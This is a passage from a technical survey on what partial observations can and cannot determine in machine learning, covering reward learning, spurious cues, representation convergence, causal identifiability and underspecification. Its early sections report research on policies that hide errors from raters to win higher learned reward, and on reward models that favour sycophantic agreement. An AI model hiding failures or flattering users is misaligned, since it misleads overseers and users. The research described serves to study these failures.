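The failure has a mathematical explanation. Write the returns as a vector G and the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B**, so that the rater's expectations are **B**G. Adding a vector G′ with **B**G′ = 0 to the returns changes none of the rater's choices. In the three-outcome example, the trusting rater's expectation for A and B is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Returns of 5 for A and 20 for B also give 8. Even unlimited comparisons from this rater could not rule out that B, the worst outcome, is the best. (A later section covers the general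 case of two worlds that produce the same data.)

The remaining ambiguity is smaller if returns are sums of rewards for individual states, because G′ must then be such a sum too. The paper expresses the ambiguity as

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**,

where ker **B** contains the changes that the rater cannot notice, and im **Γ** the returns that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. If only the zero vector is in both, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

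A rater's comparisons can determine the return for each course of events even when the rater can't tell two of them apart. In another software example, a quiet success looks the same as no attempt, so the rater judges both by an average of their returns. Other sequences that the rater can identify determine the return for making no attempt, and the return for a quiet success then follows from the average. In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide failures. The comparisons determine only the average return for those two cases, so a reward that strongly favors hiding errors fits the feedback perfectly.

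When no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. The method is still far from practical, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling people's expectations about the features that matter to them, or letting raters question the system.

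### Spurious cues in post-training

The simulations used artificial raters and a few states. Lang and colleagues cite studies such as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of behavior like deceptive inflation in language models when raters have limited information or time.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to the data used in post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. In 10% or 90% of the training examples, the correct answers had an irrelevant property, such as containing a date. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows average accuracy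 on broader test data for Llama models of three sizes, with the 10% result before the arrow and the 90% result after it.

| Task and property of the correct answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: are between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
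| Documents: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: come from later in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: use a tiny vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

(On two other instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels.)

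Extra words and dates barely affected accuracy, but the models may still have learned to add them, because an answer with a needless date can still be right. Accuracy fell most when nearly all the correct answers were "no answer", which left few examples of real answers to learn from.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. DPO and KTO did better on math, and SFT did better on most document tasks. DPO seems the least affected by the cues, but this may only mean that it changed the models less. Its accuracy on documents stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the training data. SFT went through the data three times, while KTO and DPO went through it once. SFT's learning rate was also four times KTO's and almost seven times DPO's. Results for the models before post-training would help show how much each method changed them, but the paper does not report these.

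### Length, style and agreement

Reward models also learn cues that nobody planted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preferences for longer answers, lists and other formatting, and sycophancy (agreement with the user's stated opinions). According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the answers people chose, and earlier work found that RLHF can greatly amplify such a slight skew.

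The formula for the reward model helps explain the amplification. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will score the longer one ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2 points higher. A language model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will then choose the longer one every time, even though people only slightly prefer it.

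Two 2026 papers found that reward models still sometimes favor answers that agree with the user over correct ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* took questions that contained a user's misconception, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. *One Bias After Another* found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

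Written principles do not necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model that scores answers on named behaviors, each with a visible weight. The preferences came from Gemma, a Google language model, which judged answers by a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight for sycophancy was still positive. The researchers then required desirable behaviors to have weights of zero or more, and undesirable ones zero or less. Penalizing sycophancy made the reward model less sensitive to users' opinions.

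Correcting one bias can make a reward model worse in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections for length that weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people did prefer the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is partly relevant to quality, since some questions need a long answer.

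### Representation or objective

The reward in CoinRun was correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which a policy behaves badly but still earns a high reward. Their agents earned little reward on levels where the coin had moved, so training on such levels with the same reward could have corrected them.

It is less clear whether the CoinRun networks failed to represent the coin or represented it without using it. The critic's estimates hardly depended on the coin, but this shows only that the critic didn't use it. On Waterbirds, a linear probe found the bird in the representation of a network that relied on the background. A similar probe for the coin would help answer this question.

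In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, the policy observes the complete state but the rater doesn't. A policy can therefore represent the world perfectly and still hide errors, because hiding them earns a higher learned reward. The fault lies in the objective, which is itself a learned model. Its representation of a good outcome diverges from the world in the sense used since the first section, because it predicts the raters' choices correctly but gives wrong scores to events they could not see.

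Sycophancy can involve both kinds of failure. If raters favor agreement, a reward model that learns to favor it too has accurately learned the wrong objective. *One Bias After Another* found that the direction associated with agreement in reward models lines up with the direction for reward. The bias is therefore hard to remove with simple linear edits, which makes it partly a problem of representation.

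The remedy depends on whether the reward itself is wrong. In CoinRun, training on more varied levels fixed most of the problem because the reward for each new level was right. When raters see only part of what happened, collecting more comparisons from them would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. Those raters need to see more, or the developer needs to model what they missed.

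## The claim that models trained on different data converge on one picture of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks become more alike as they grow and learn from more data and more tasks, even when one is trained only on images and another only on text. Although different partial views of the world might be expected to produce different representations, the paper treats photographs and sentences as projections of the same underlying events. It hypothesizes that networks that model either of them well approach a shared statistical model of those events. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. If the hypothesis is right, scale should gradually make up for the partial view that any one kind of data provides.

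### Counting shared neighbors

Two networks' representations cannot be matched number by number, because the lists have different lengths and no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network places close together. They take n images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's k nearest neighbors in both representations. Their score is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

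m = (1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k,

where N_image(i) is the set of k items whose images are closest to image i, and N_text(i) is the same for captions. Here is an invented example with n = 5 and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest by image | Nearest by caption | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cat on a sofa | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2. Dog on a sofa | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3. Dog on a beach | 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 |
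| 4. Ship at sea | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 5. Empty sofa | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |

The vision model groups the items more by setting and the language model more by subject. The score is 7/10 = 0.7, but neighbors chosen at random would score k/(n − 1) = 0.5 on average. The dog on the sofa is a neighbor of the ship in both models only because the set contains nothing closer.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbors two models had in common. Models that solved more of 19 standard vision tasks had more similar representations. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions together, matched the language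 models best, but the match weakened after further training on ImageNet's labels.

The highest alignment score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, meaning that the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of ten neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

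### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. But this tendency can also make networks converge on a shortcut, as in the earlier test with digits and vehicles.

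Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about an idealized world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a caption. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. By Bayes' rule, the best possible answer depends on how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. In the best solution, the similarity of two representations is therefore

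f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. A table of the similarities between all pairs is called a kernel.

The last step assumes that each event always produces the same observation and that different events produce different ones. Each image or caption then corresponds to exactly one event and has the same probability as that event. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption is why a learner that sees only images and one that sees only captions arrive at the same kernel.

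### Lossy and selective observations

Real captions leave out some of what images show. Suppose red buses, blue buses and phone boxes each make up 10% of a city's events. A red bus and a phone box account for 3% of pairs, and a blue bus and a phone box for 1%. From images, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a phone box is ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 for red buses and ln(0.01/0.01) = 0 for blue ones. If both are captioned only as "a bus", the PMI is ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.69 for each, and adding more captions doesn't change it.

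Huh and colleagues concede that their argument strictly holds only if no information is lost. They ask whether language can describe the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information two models' inputs share, along with the models' capacity, may limit how alike the models can become. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did raise agreement between language and vision models.

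The argument also applies only to the events that enter the data. In the town from the first section, ear and throat infections were independent, so their PMI was zero. In the clinic's records of 1,900 people, 1,000 had an ear infection, 1,000 had a throat infection, and 100 had both, which gives a PMI of ln(0.19) = −1.66. A network trained on the clinic's written notes and another trained on its photographs of ears and throats could both learn −1.66 and so agree exactly, even though the correct value for the town is zero.

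If images and text select events differently, the kernels learned from them will differ even when each observation is complete. Reporting bias has this effect. For example, writers mention a banana's color mainly when the color is unusual. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, but don't claim that scale removes those biases.

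### Larger samples and stricter measures

The problem with the ship in the small example also affects the real test, because 1,024 images offer few close neighbors. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidates. For one vision model and one language model, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices don't match even though both are sensible.

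Finding the same ten neighbors is harder among 15 million candidates, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large sets. The drop is therefore specific to comparisons between images and text. It also doesn't mean that the models share nothing. A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level of ten in 15 million, whereas 0.135 was only 14 times chance in the small set. (The paper gives a ratio of about 800, which would be right for a million candidates.)

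When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of candidates as neighbors, the score stayed about the same regardless of the number of candidates. The original test counted ten neighbors out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it mostly measured agreement on broad categories.

Poor captions could explain the remaining differences, so the researchers had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure of how similarly two models rank the distances between all images, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. The paper locates the disagreement in fine detail, but this fits poorly with the 77–85% that the same measure reached within single classes, such as one breed of dog.

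They also tested whether newer language models continued the upward trend. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study matched vision models less closely than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted text or answered commonsense questions. They kept the vision models fixed, which could limit the agreement, though the result was the same for all four sizes of vision model.

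Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some measures give higher scores to larger models even when the representations are unrelated. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, of which researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole comparison each time. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

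max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly the scores rose with the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
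| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. However, Koepke and colleagues calculate that even these neighbors are only broadly similar.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a shared kernel implies that the models agree on distances, whereas the neighbor score ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested this by counting a shared relation only if both models also gave it a similar distance. Agreement fell toward zero as this requirement became stricter. The evidence therefore supports a weaker kind of convergence than the mathematical argument predicts.

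Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on a fixed number of neighbors also fell in larger sets of captioned videos and sounds. Better language models matched the video model slightly more closely but the audio model no more closely, perhaps because the captions for the sounds were very short. Gröger and colleagues found a clear rise in shared neighbors for video, but only with the larger video models.

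### One skull, two networks

Even two networks that always give the same output can work differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a color. Users chose parents from 15 images at a time, and the program randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation.

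Running such a network on every pixel shows its output for every possible input, and researchers can also draw each internal neuron's response as an image. Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull, rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its calculations, and gave a copy random weights. They trained the copy to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections, and the two pictures looked the same.

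Left-right symmetry appeared in the evolved network's early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained copy contained an irregular patchwork that became symmetric only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved skull opened its mouth or winked, but the copy's skull became distorted. They call the copy's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

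The proposed explanation is the order of learning. The evolved skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a face, so later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained the copy to match the finished skull from the start. Missing data cannot be the cause, because the copy was trained on every pixel.

The difference could depend on how one looks at the network, because a representation can seem disordered neuron by neuron but orderly along other directions. Kumar and colleagues tried other directions and also changed the weights in random directions, and the evolved network still varied more meaningfully than the copy. A greater difficulty is that Picbreeder's users kept images whose offspring they found interesting, which favors networks that change in meaningful ways, while the copy only had to match one image.

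Results from a network trained on one image of a skull may not apply to large language models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might more easily learn a single representation of symmetry. Huh and colleagues expect convergence from training on many tasks, so a network trained on one image is not a counterexample to their hypothesis. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also found that gradient descent can produce orderly solutions to the Picbreeder task, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

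The evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. As Kumar and colleagues note, it may have learned one general method of adding, or more examples may have covered the gaps between several methods. Its answers alone don't show which of these happened.

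Two follow-ups suggest that the internal difference is real and affects later learning. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced the human users with AI agents, and a skull they evolved also changed more smoothly than one produced directly by gradient descent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared evolved and trained networks with identical outputs and reported that the orderly ones retained more of what they had learned when trained on something new.

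### When agreement is evidence about the world

The neighbor score measures how similarly two models group items, not how accurate they are. The two models in the five-item example could both describe every picture correctly and still score only 0.7, because they group the pictures differently. The two clinic networks would score 1 even though they make the same mistake. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging, but objects that in Huh and colleagues' own derivation they converge on a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generated the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

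Agreement between models is better evidence about the world when their data were collected in ways that miss different things. Web images and web text miss many of the same things, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and often write about their photographs. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories, though they did not measure how much of the agreement comes from the overlap. Models whose data have the same gaps can also make the same errors. Nearly all the leading models of 2025 miscounted the legs of five-legged dogs. Models that are more accurate on old photographs may also be more accurate on new ones and still share errors.

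A study of scientific models suggests that models may converge only on inputs similar to their training data. According to Envisioning's *platonic representation hypothesis*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Better models had more similar representations of examples like those in their training data. On examples very different from that data, most models collapsed to representations that contained little information.

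Comparing models with measurements from outside their training data is more informative than comparing them with each other. Huh and colleagues built one map of colors from how often pixel colors occurred near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of color words. All of them resembled CIELAB, a standard color space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. The match is good evidence that both images and text contain the structure of human color vision, but weaker evidence about light itself, because CIELAB describes how people see colors rather than the physical spectrum.

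## What partial observations can and cannot determine

Models can agree and still be wrong if their data fit more than one world. Suppose a machine has two lights, X and Y, and a log shows that they always match. Half of the time both are on, and half of the time both are off. The machine could work in at least two ways:

| | Direct world | Common-cause world |
|---|---|---|
| What sets X | A coin toss | A hidden coin toss |
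| What sets Y | X | The same hidden toss |
| The log | Both on 50%, both off 50% | Both on 50%, both off 50% |
| Chance that Y is on after someone forces X on | 100% | 50% |

A model that predicts Y from X is right every time on either log. If someone starts switching X by hand, the model stays right in the direct world but is right only half the time in the common-cause world. A longer log would not help tell the two worlds apart, because both would produce the same log.

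A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every world that satisfies the stated assumptions and produces the same distribution of observed data. The chance that Y is on when X happens to be on is identifiable from the log, but the chance that Y is on after someone forces X on is not. The force on a planet of unknown mass, discussed earlier, is also unidentifiable. Because the definition assumes unlimited data, a larger sample of the same kind would not make these quantities identifiable.

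### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show that the problem with the lights is general. They describe a world by a structural causal model, in which a formula computes each variable from other variables and from background chance. Such a model answers three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged in layers:

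- Seeing: how likely is Y when X happens to be 1? This is P(Y | X = 1).
- Doing: how likely is Y if someone sets X to 1? This is P(Y | do(X = 1)).
- Imagining: X was 1 and Y was 0. Would Y have been 1 if X had been 0?

In their medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A model trained on the records could predict survival well as long as doctors kept prescribing the same way, and still be a poor guide to whether everyone should take the drug.

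The causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in a higher layer. Answers about seeing never determine all the answers about doing, because for every structural causal model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Answers about doing do determine all the answers about imagining in some models, including the direct world above. But these models have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

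Even a perfect experiment may not determine how a treatment affects each patient. Suppose that in a randomized trial, half of the treated patients survive and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so the trial can't determine whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

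The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It means that some causal questions remain open unless the researcher adds assumptions, but it doesn't rule out answering others from observations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise write that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed for associations.

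An example with three lights shows how causal assumptions can help determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose Z copies X with 10% errors and Y copies Z with 20% errors. If X is forced on, Y will be on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the chain instead runs from Y through Z to X, the observations are the same, but forcing X on leaves Y at its usual 50% chance of being on. Someone who knows that X comes first and that no hidden cause connects the lights can read the 74% directly from the observations.

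### Rotating the hidden factors

A learner often has to infer the quantities of interest from what it observes, such as an object's size and brightness from the pixels of a picture. Researchers call a representation disentangled if it gives each of these quantities its own number, so that changing one quantity changes only that number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabeled data alone.

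The simplest case uses two independent factors, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the center, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. Any program that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ has a counterpart that starts from w₁ and w₂, converts them back, and draws exactly the same pictures. If size and brightness are the true factors, the w's are entangled, because making an object larger changes both. If the w's are the true factors, then z₁ and z₂ are entangled. The pictures fit both descriptions equally well.

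Locatello and colleagues prove that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors completely and leave their distribution unchanged. This includes uniform distributions, which a plain rotation would change. The proof assumes independent factors, but the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. But they also found no evidence that disentangled representations needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. For such tasks, it may not matter much whether a network learns a disentangled representation.

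The theorem applies to arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. A model with a suitable inductive bias can therefore find those factors, but the unlabeled data aren't enough to confirm that it has.

### Information that settles the question

One way to rule out the rotated factors is to record an auxiliary variable, an extra measurement that affects the factors. Suppose each picture comes with the time of day, and sizes vary more at night, so that z₁ has variance 4 instead of 1. The covariance of the rotated factors at night is then

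(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5,

so they are no longer independent. A learner that assumes the true factors are independent both by day and by night can reject the rotation. The time of day helps only because it affects the two factors differently. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance would still be zero. When the factors combine in an arbitrary nonlinear way, the auxiliary variable has to change them in more ways than this for a proof to work.

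Assumptions about how the data arise can also be enough to identify the underlying factors. Locatello and colleagues mention a classical result for linear mixtures, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors. If the factors are independent and don't follow bell curves, the data determine them.

The most direct way to tell the two worlds apart is to intervene by forcing light X on and watching light Y. If Y stays off even once, that rules out the direct world. If Y comes on ten times out of ten, the direct world is far more likely, because in the common-cause world only one in 1,024 sets of ten trials would give this result.

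Observing several environments can replace an intervention, but only if they differ in the right way. A second machine whose coin lands on "on" 70% of the time would not help, because its lights would still always match. A machine with a loose contact that sometimes flips X would reveal the difference, because Y follows the flipped X only in the direct world.

Invariant prediction makes this idea into a method. It looks for a set of inputs V with the same relation to the answer in any two environments e and e′:

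P_e(Y | V) = P_e′(Y | V).

Invariant prediction looks for a set of inputs whose relationship to the outcome Y stays the same across environments. Invariant risk minimization, from the Waterbirds section, extends this idea to learned representations. Such a set of inputs may not exist if some causes of Y are unobserved and change between environments. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) tested invariant prediction on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as inputs and each day as an environment. The method rejected every set of measurements, so it predicted rentals without using the weather. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression.

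### Bounds instead of a single answer

Data that don't determine a quantity may still limit it to a range. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. Suppose a study records the outcomes of 80% of its participants, and 60% of those outcomes are positive. If q is the unknown share of positives among the missing outcomes, the true rate is

P(Y = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q.

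Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the true rate lies between 48% and 68%. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the outcomes are missing, and a larger study with the same share missing wouldn't narrow it. Assumptions can:

| Assumption about the missing outcomes | True rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| Positive no more often than the recorded ones | 48% to 60% |
| Between 30% and 70% positive | 54% to 62% |
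| Positive exactly as often as the recorded ones | 60% |

The last row shows the result of the usual practice of ignoring missing data. Its single number looks more precise than the range in the first row, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption.

The same calculation works for interventions, since nobody sees what would have happened to untreated people under treatment. In the log of the two lights, X and Y were on together half of the time. For the other half, forcing X on might or might not have turned Y on. The chance that Y is on after someone forces X on is therefore between 50%, as in the common-cause world, and 100%, as in the direct world.

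For the drug in the medical example, 21.5% of all patients took it and survived, and 71% didn't take it. If everyone took it, survival would be somewhere between 21.5% and 92.5%. If nobody did, it would be between 22.7% and 51.7%. So the drug's effect could be anything from −30 to +70 percentage points, and the true effect is −15. Without further assumptions, bounds of this kind always include zero, so they can't show whether a treatment helps or harms.

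Knowing the observation process can narrow a range of possible values to a single value. The clinic in the first section had records for 1,900 people, of whom 1,000 had a throat infection. An analyst who knows that the town has 10,000 people, but not how the clinic selects whom to record, can conclude only that between 10% and 91% of the town has a throat infection. If the analyst also learns that the clinic records everyone with an ear or throat infection, the answer is exactly 10%.

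### Equal test scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and recovers at a rate of γ per day. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, so early data determine the difference between the two numbers but not each one. Two invented epidemics show how much this can matter:

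| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per infected person per day, β | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Recovery rate per day, γ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Early growth rate, β − γ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 6% | 30% |

Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, and held-out data from those weeks can't show which is right. A program that fits β and γ to early data will return one of many possible pairs, depending on where its search begins.

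D'Amour and colleagues found similar behavior in large networks. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and got nearly identical scores on held-out data. The networks' scores differed more on stress tests, which check a model under particular conditions that matter in use. For example, networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs scored differently on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data.

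A random seed contains no information about eyes or cameras, so if changing it changes the result of a stress test, the data and the training procedure together did not determine that behavior. But networks trained with different seeds may also share an inductive bias and all make the same mistake, as when the networks in the Waterbirds section relied on a handwritten digit and ignored the vehicle below it. A stress test with mismatched images would reveal such a shortcut, but comparing seeds would not.

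### Shifts that leave the same trace

Developers often have unlabeled inputs from the place where they will use a model, and they could try to adapt the model to these. Zuo and Wang show when this can't work. In their example, the outcome Y depends on an observed cause C₂ and a hidden cause C₁. The input X doesn't affect Y but contains information about the hidden cause:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

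The hidden cause might be how ill a patient is, and X a laboratory reading. If C₁, C₂ and both noise terms have variance 1, the best predictor of Y without X is C₂, and the best one with X is 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. Readings at a new hospital might vary much more, either because its patients differ more in how ill they are or because its laboratory is less precise. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error when the added variance is 8.

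| Situation | Variance of X | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause varies more | 11 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| X contains more noise | 11 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same in the last two rows, but a developer should keep X if the patients vary more and drop it if the laboratory is less precise. If the developer could adjust the predictor freely, the best weight on X would be 0.9 for the varied patients and 0.1 for the imprecise laboratory. No method that uses only unlabeled inputs can choose correctly in both cases. Some outcomes from the new hospital would distinguish them, because the variance of Y would be 11 with the varied patients and 3 with the imprecise laboratory.

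Unlabeled inputs can still be useful when different shifts affect them differently. Zuo and Wang's method learns from several training environments when to use X. In simulations without the ambiguous pair of shifts, its average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it.

### What an agent's decisions reveal

If data often fail to determine how the world works, a system that copes with every change must have obtained the missing information somehow. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff depending on the state of the world.

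The two lights show how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be on and wins 1 point if it is right. It is told that someone will force X on with probability q and will otherwise force Y off. If p is the chance that Y is on after someone forces X on, then Y will be on with probability qp, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when qp reaches 1/2. An observer can therefore work out the effect of X on Y from the value of q at which a perfect agent changes its bet. A change at q = 0.5 means p = 1, as in the direct world, and a change at q = 0.625 would mean p = 0.8. In the common-cause world p is 0.5, so the agent never has a reason to change its bet.

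Richens and Everitt extend this to networks of causes. From an optimal agent's decisions under all the relevant changes, an observer can almost always reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. For example, an agent that may lose up to 0.1 points per bet could switch its bet anywhere between qp = 0.45 and qp = 0.55, so a switch at q = 0.625 would show only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

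The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under every local intervention on every variable, and under every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The best decision depends on the state of the world, and the decision doesn't affect that state. (*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on tasks where it does.)

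The agent also knows which change occurred. This makes the result stronger, since an agent that can cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones. But Richens and Everitt note that a new selection bias is not naturally an intervention of this kind, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a model that moves from a clinic's records to the whole town.

### World models in agents with many goals

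A second theorem considers many goals in one world instead of many changes in the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for several different things. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is more than the Othello networks' representation of the board, which records only the current state.

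Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps and reaches it with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If it does this for all such goals, its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

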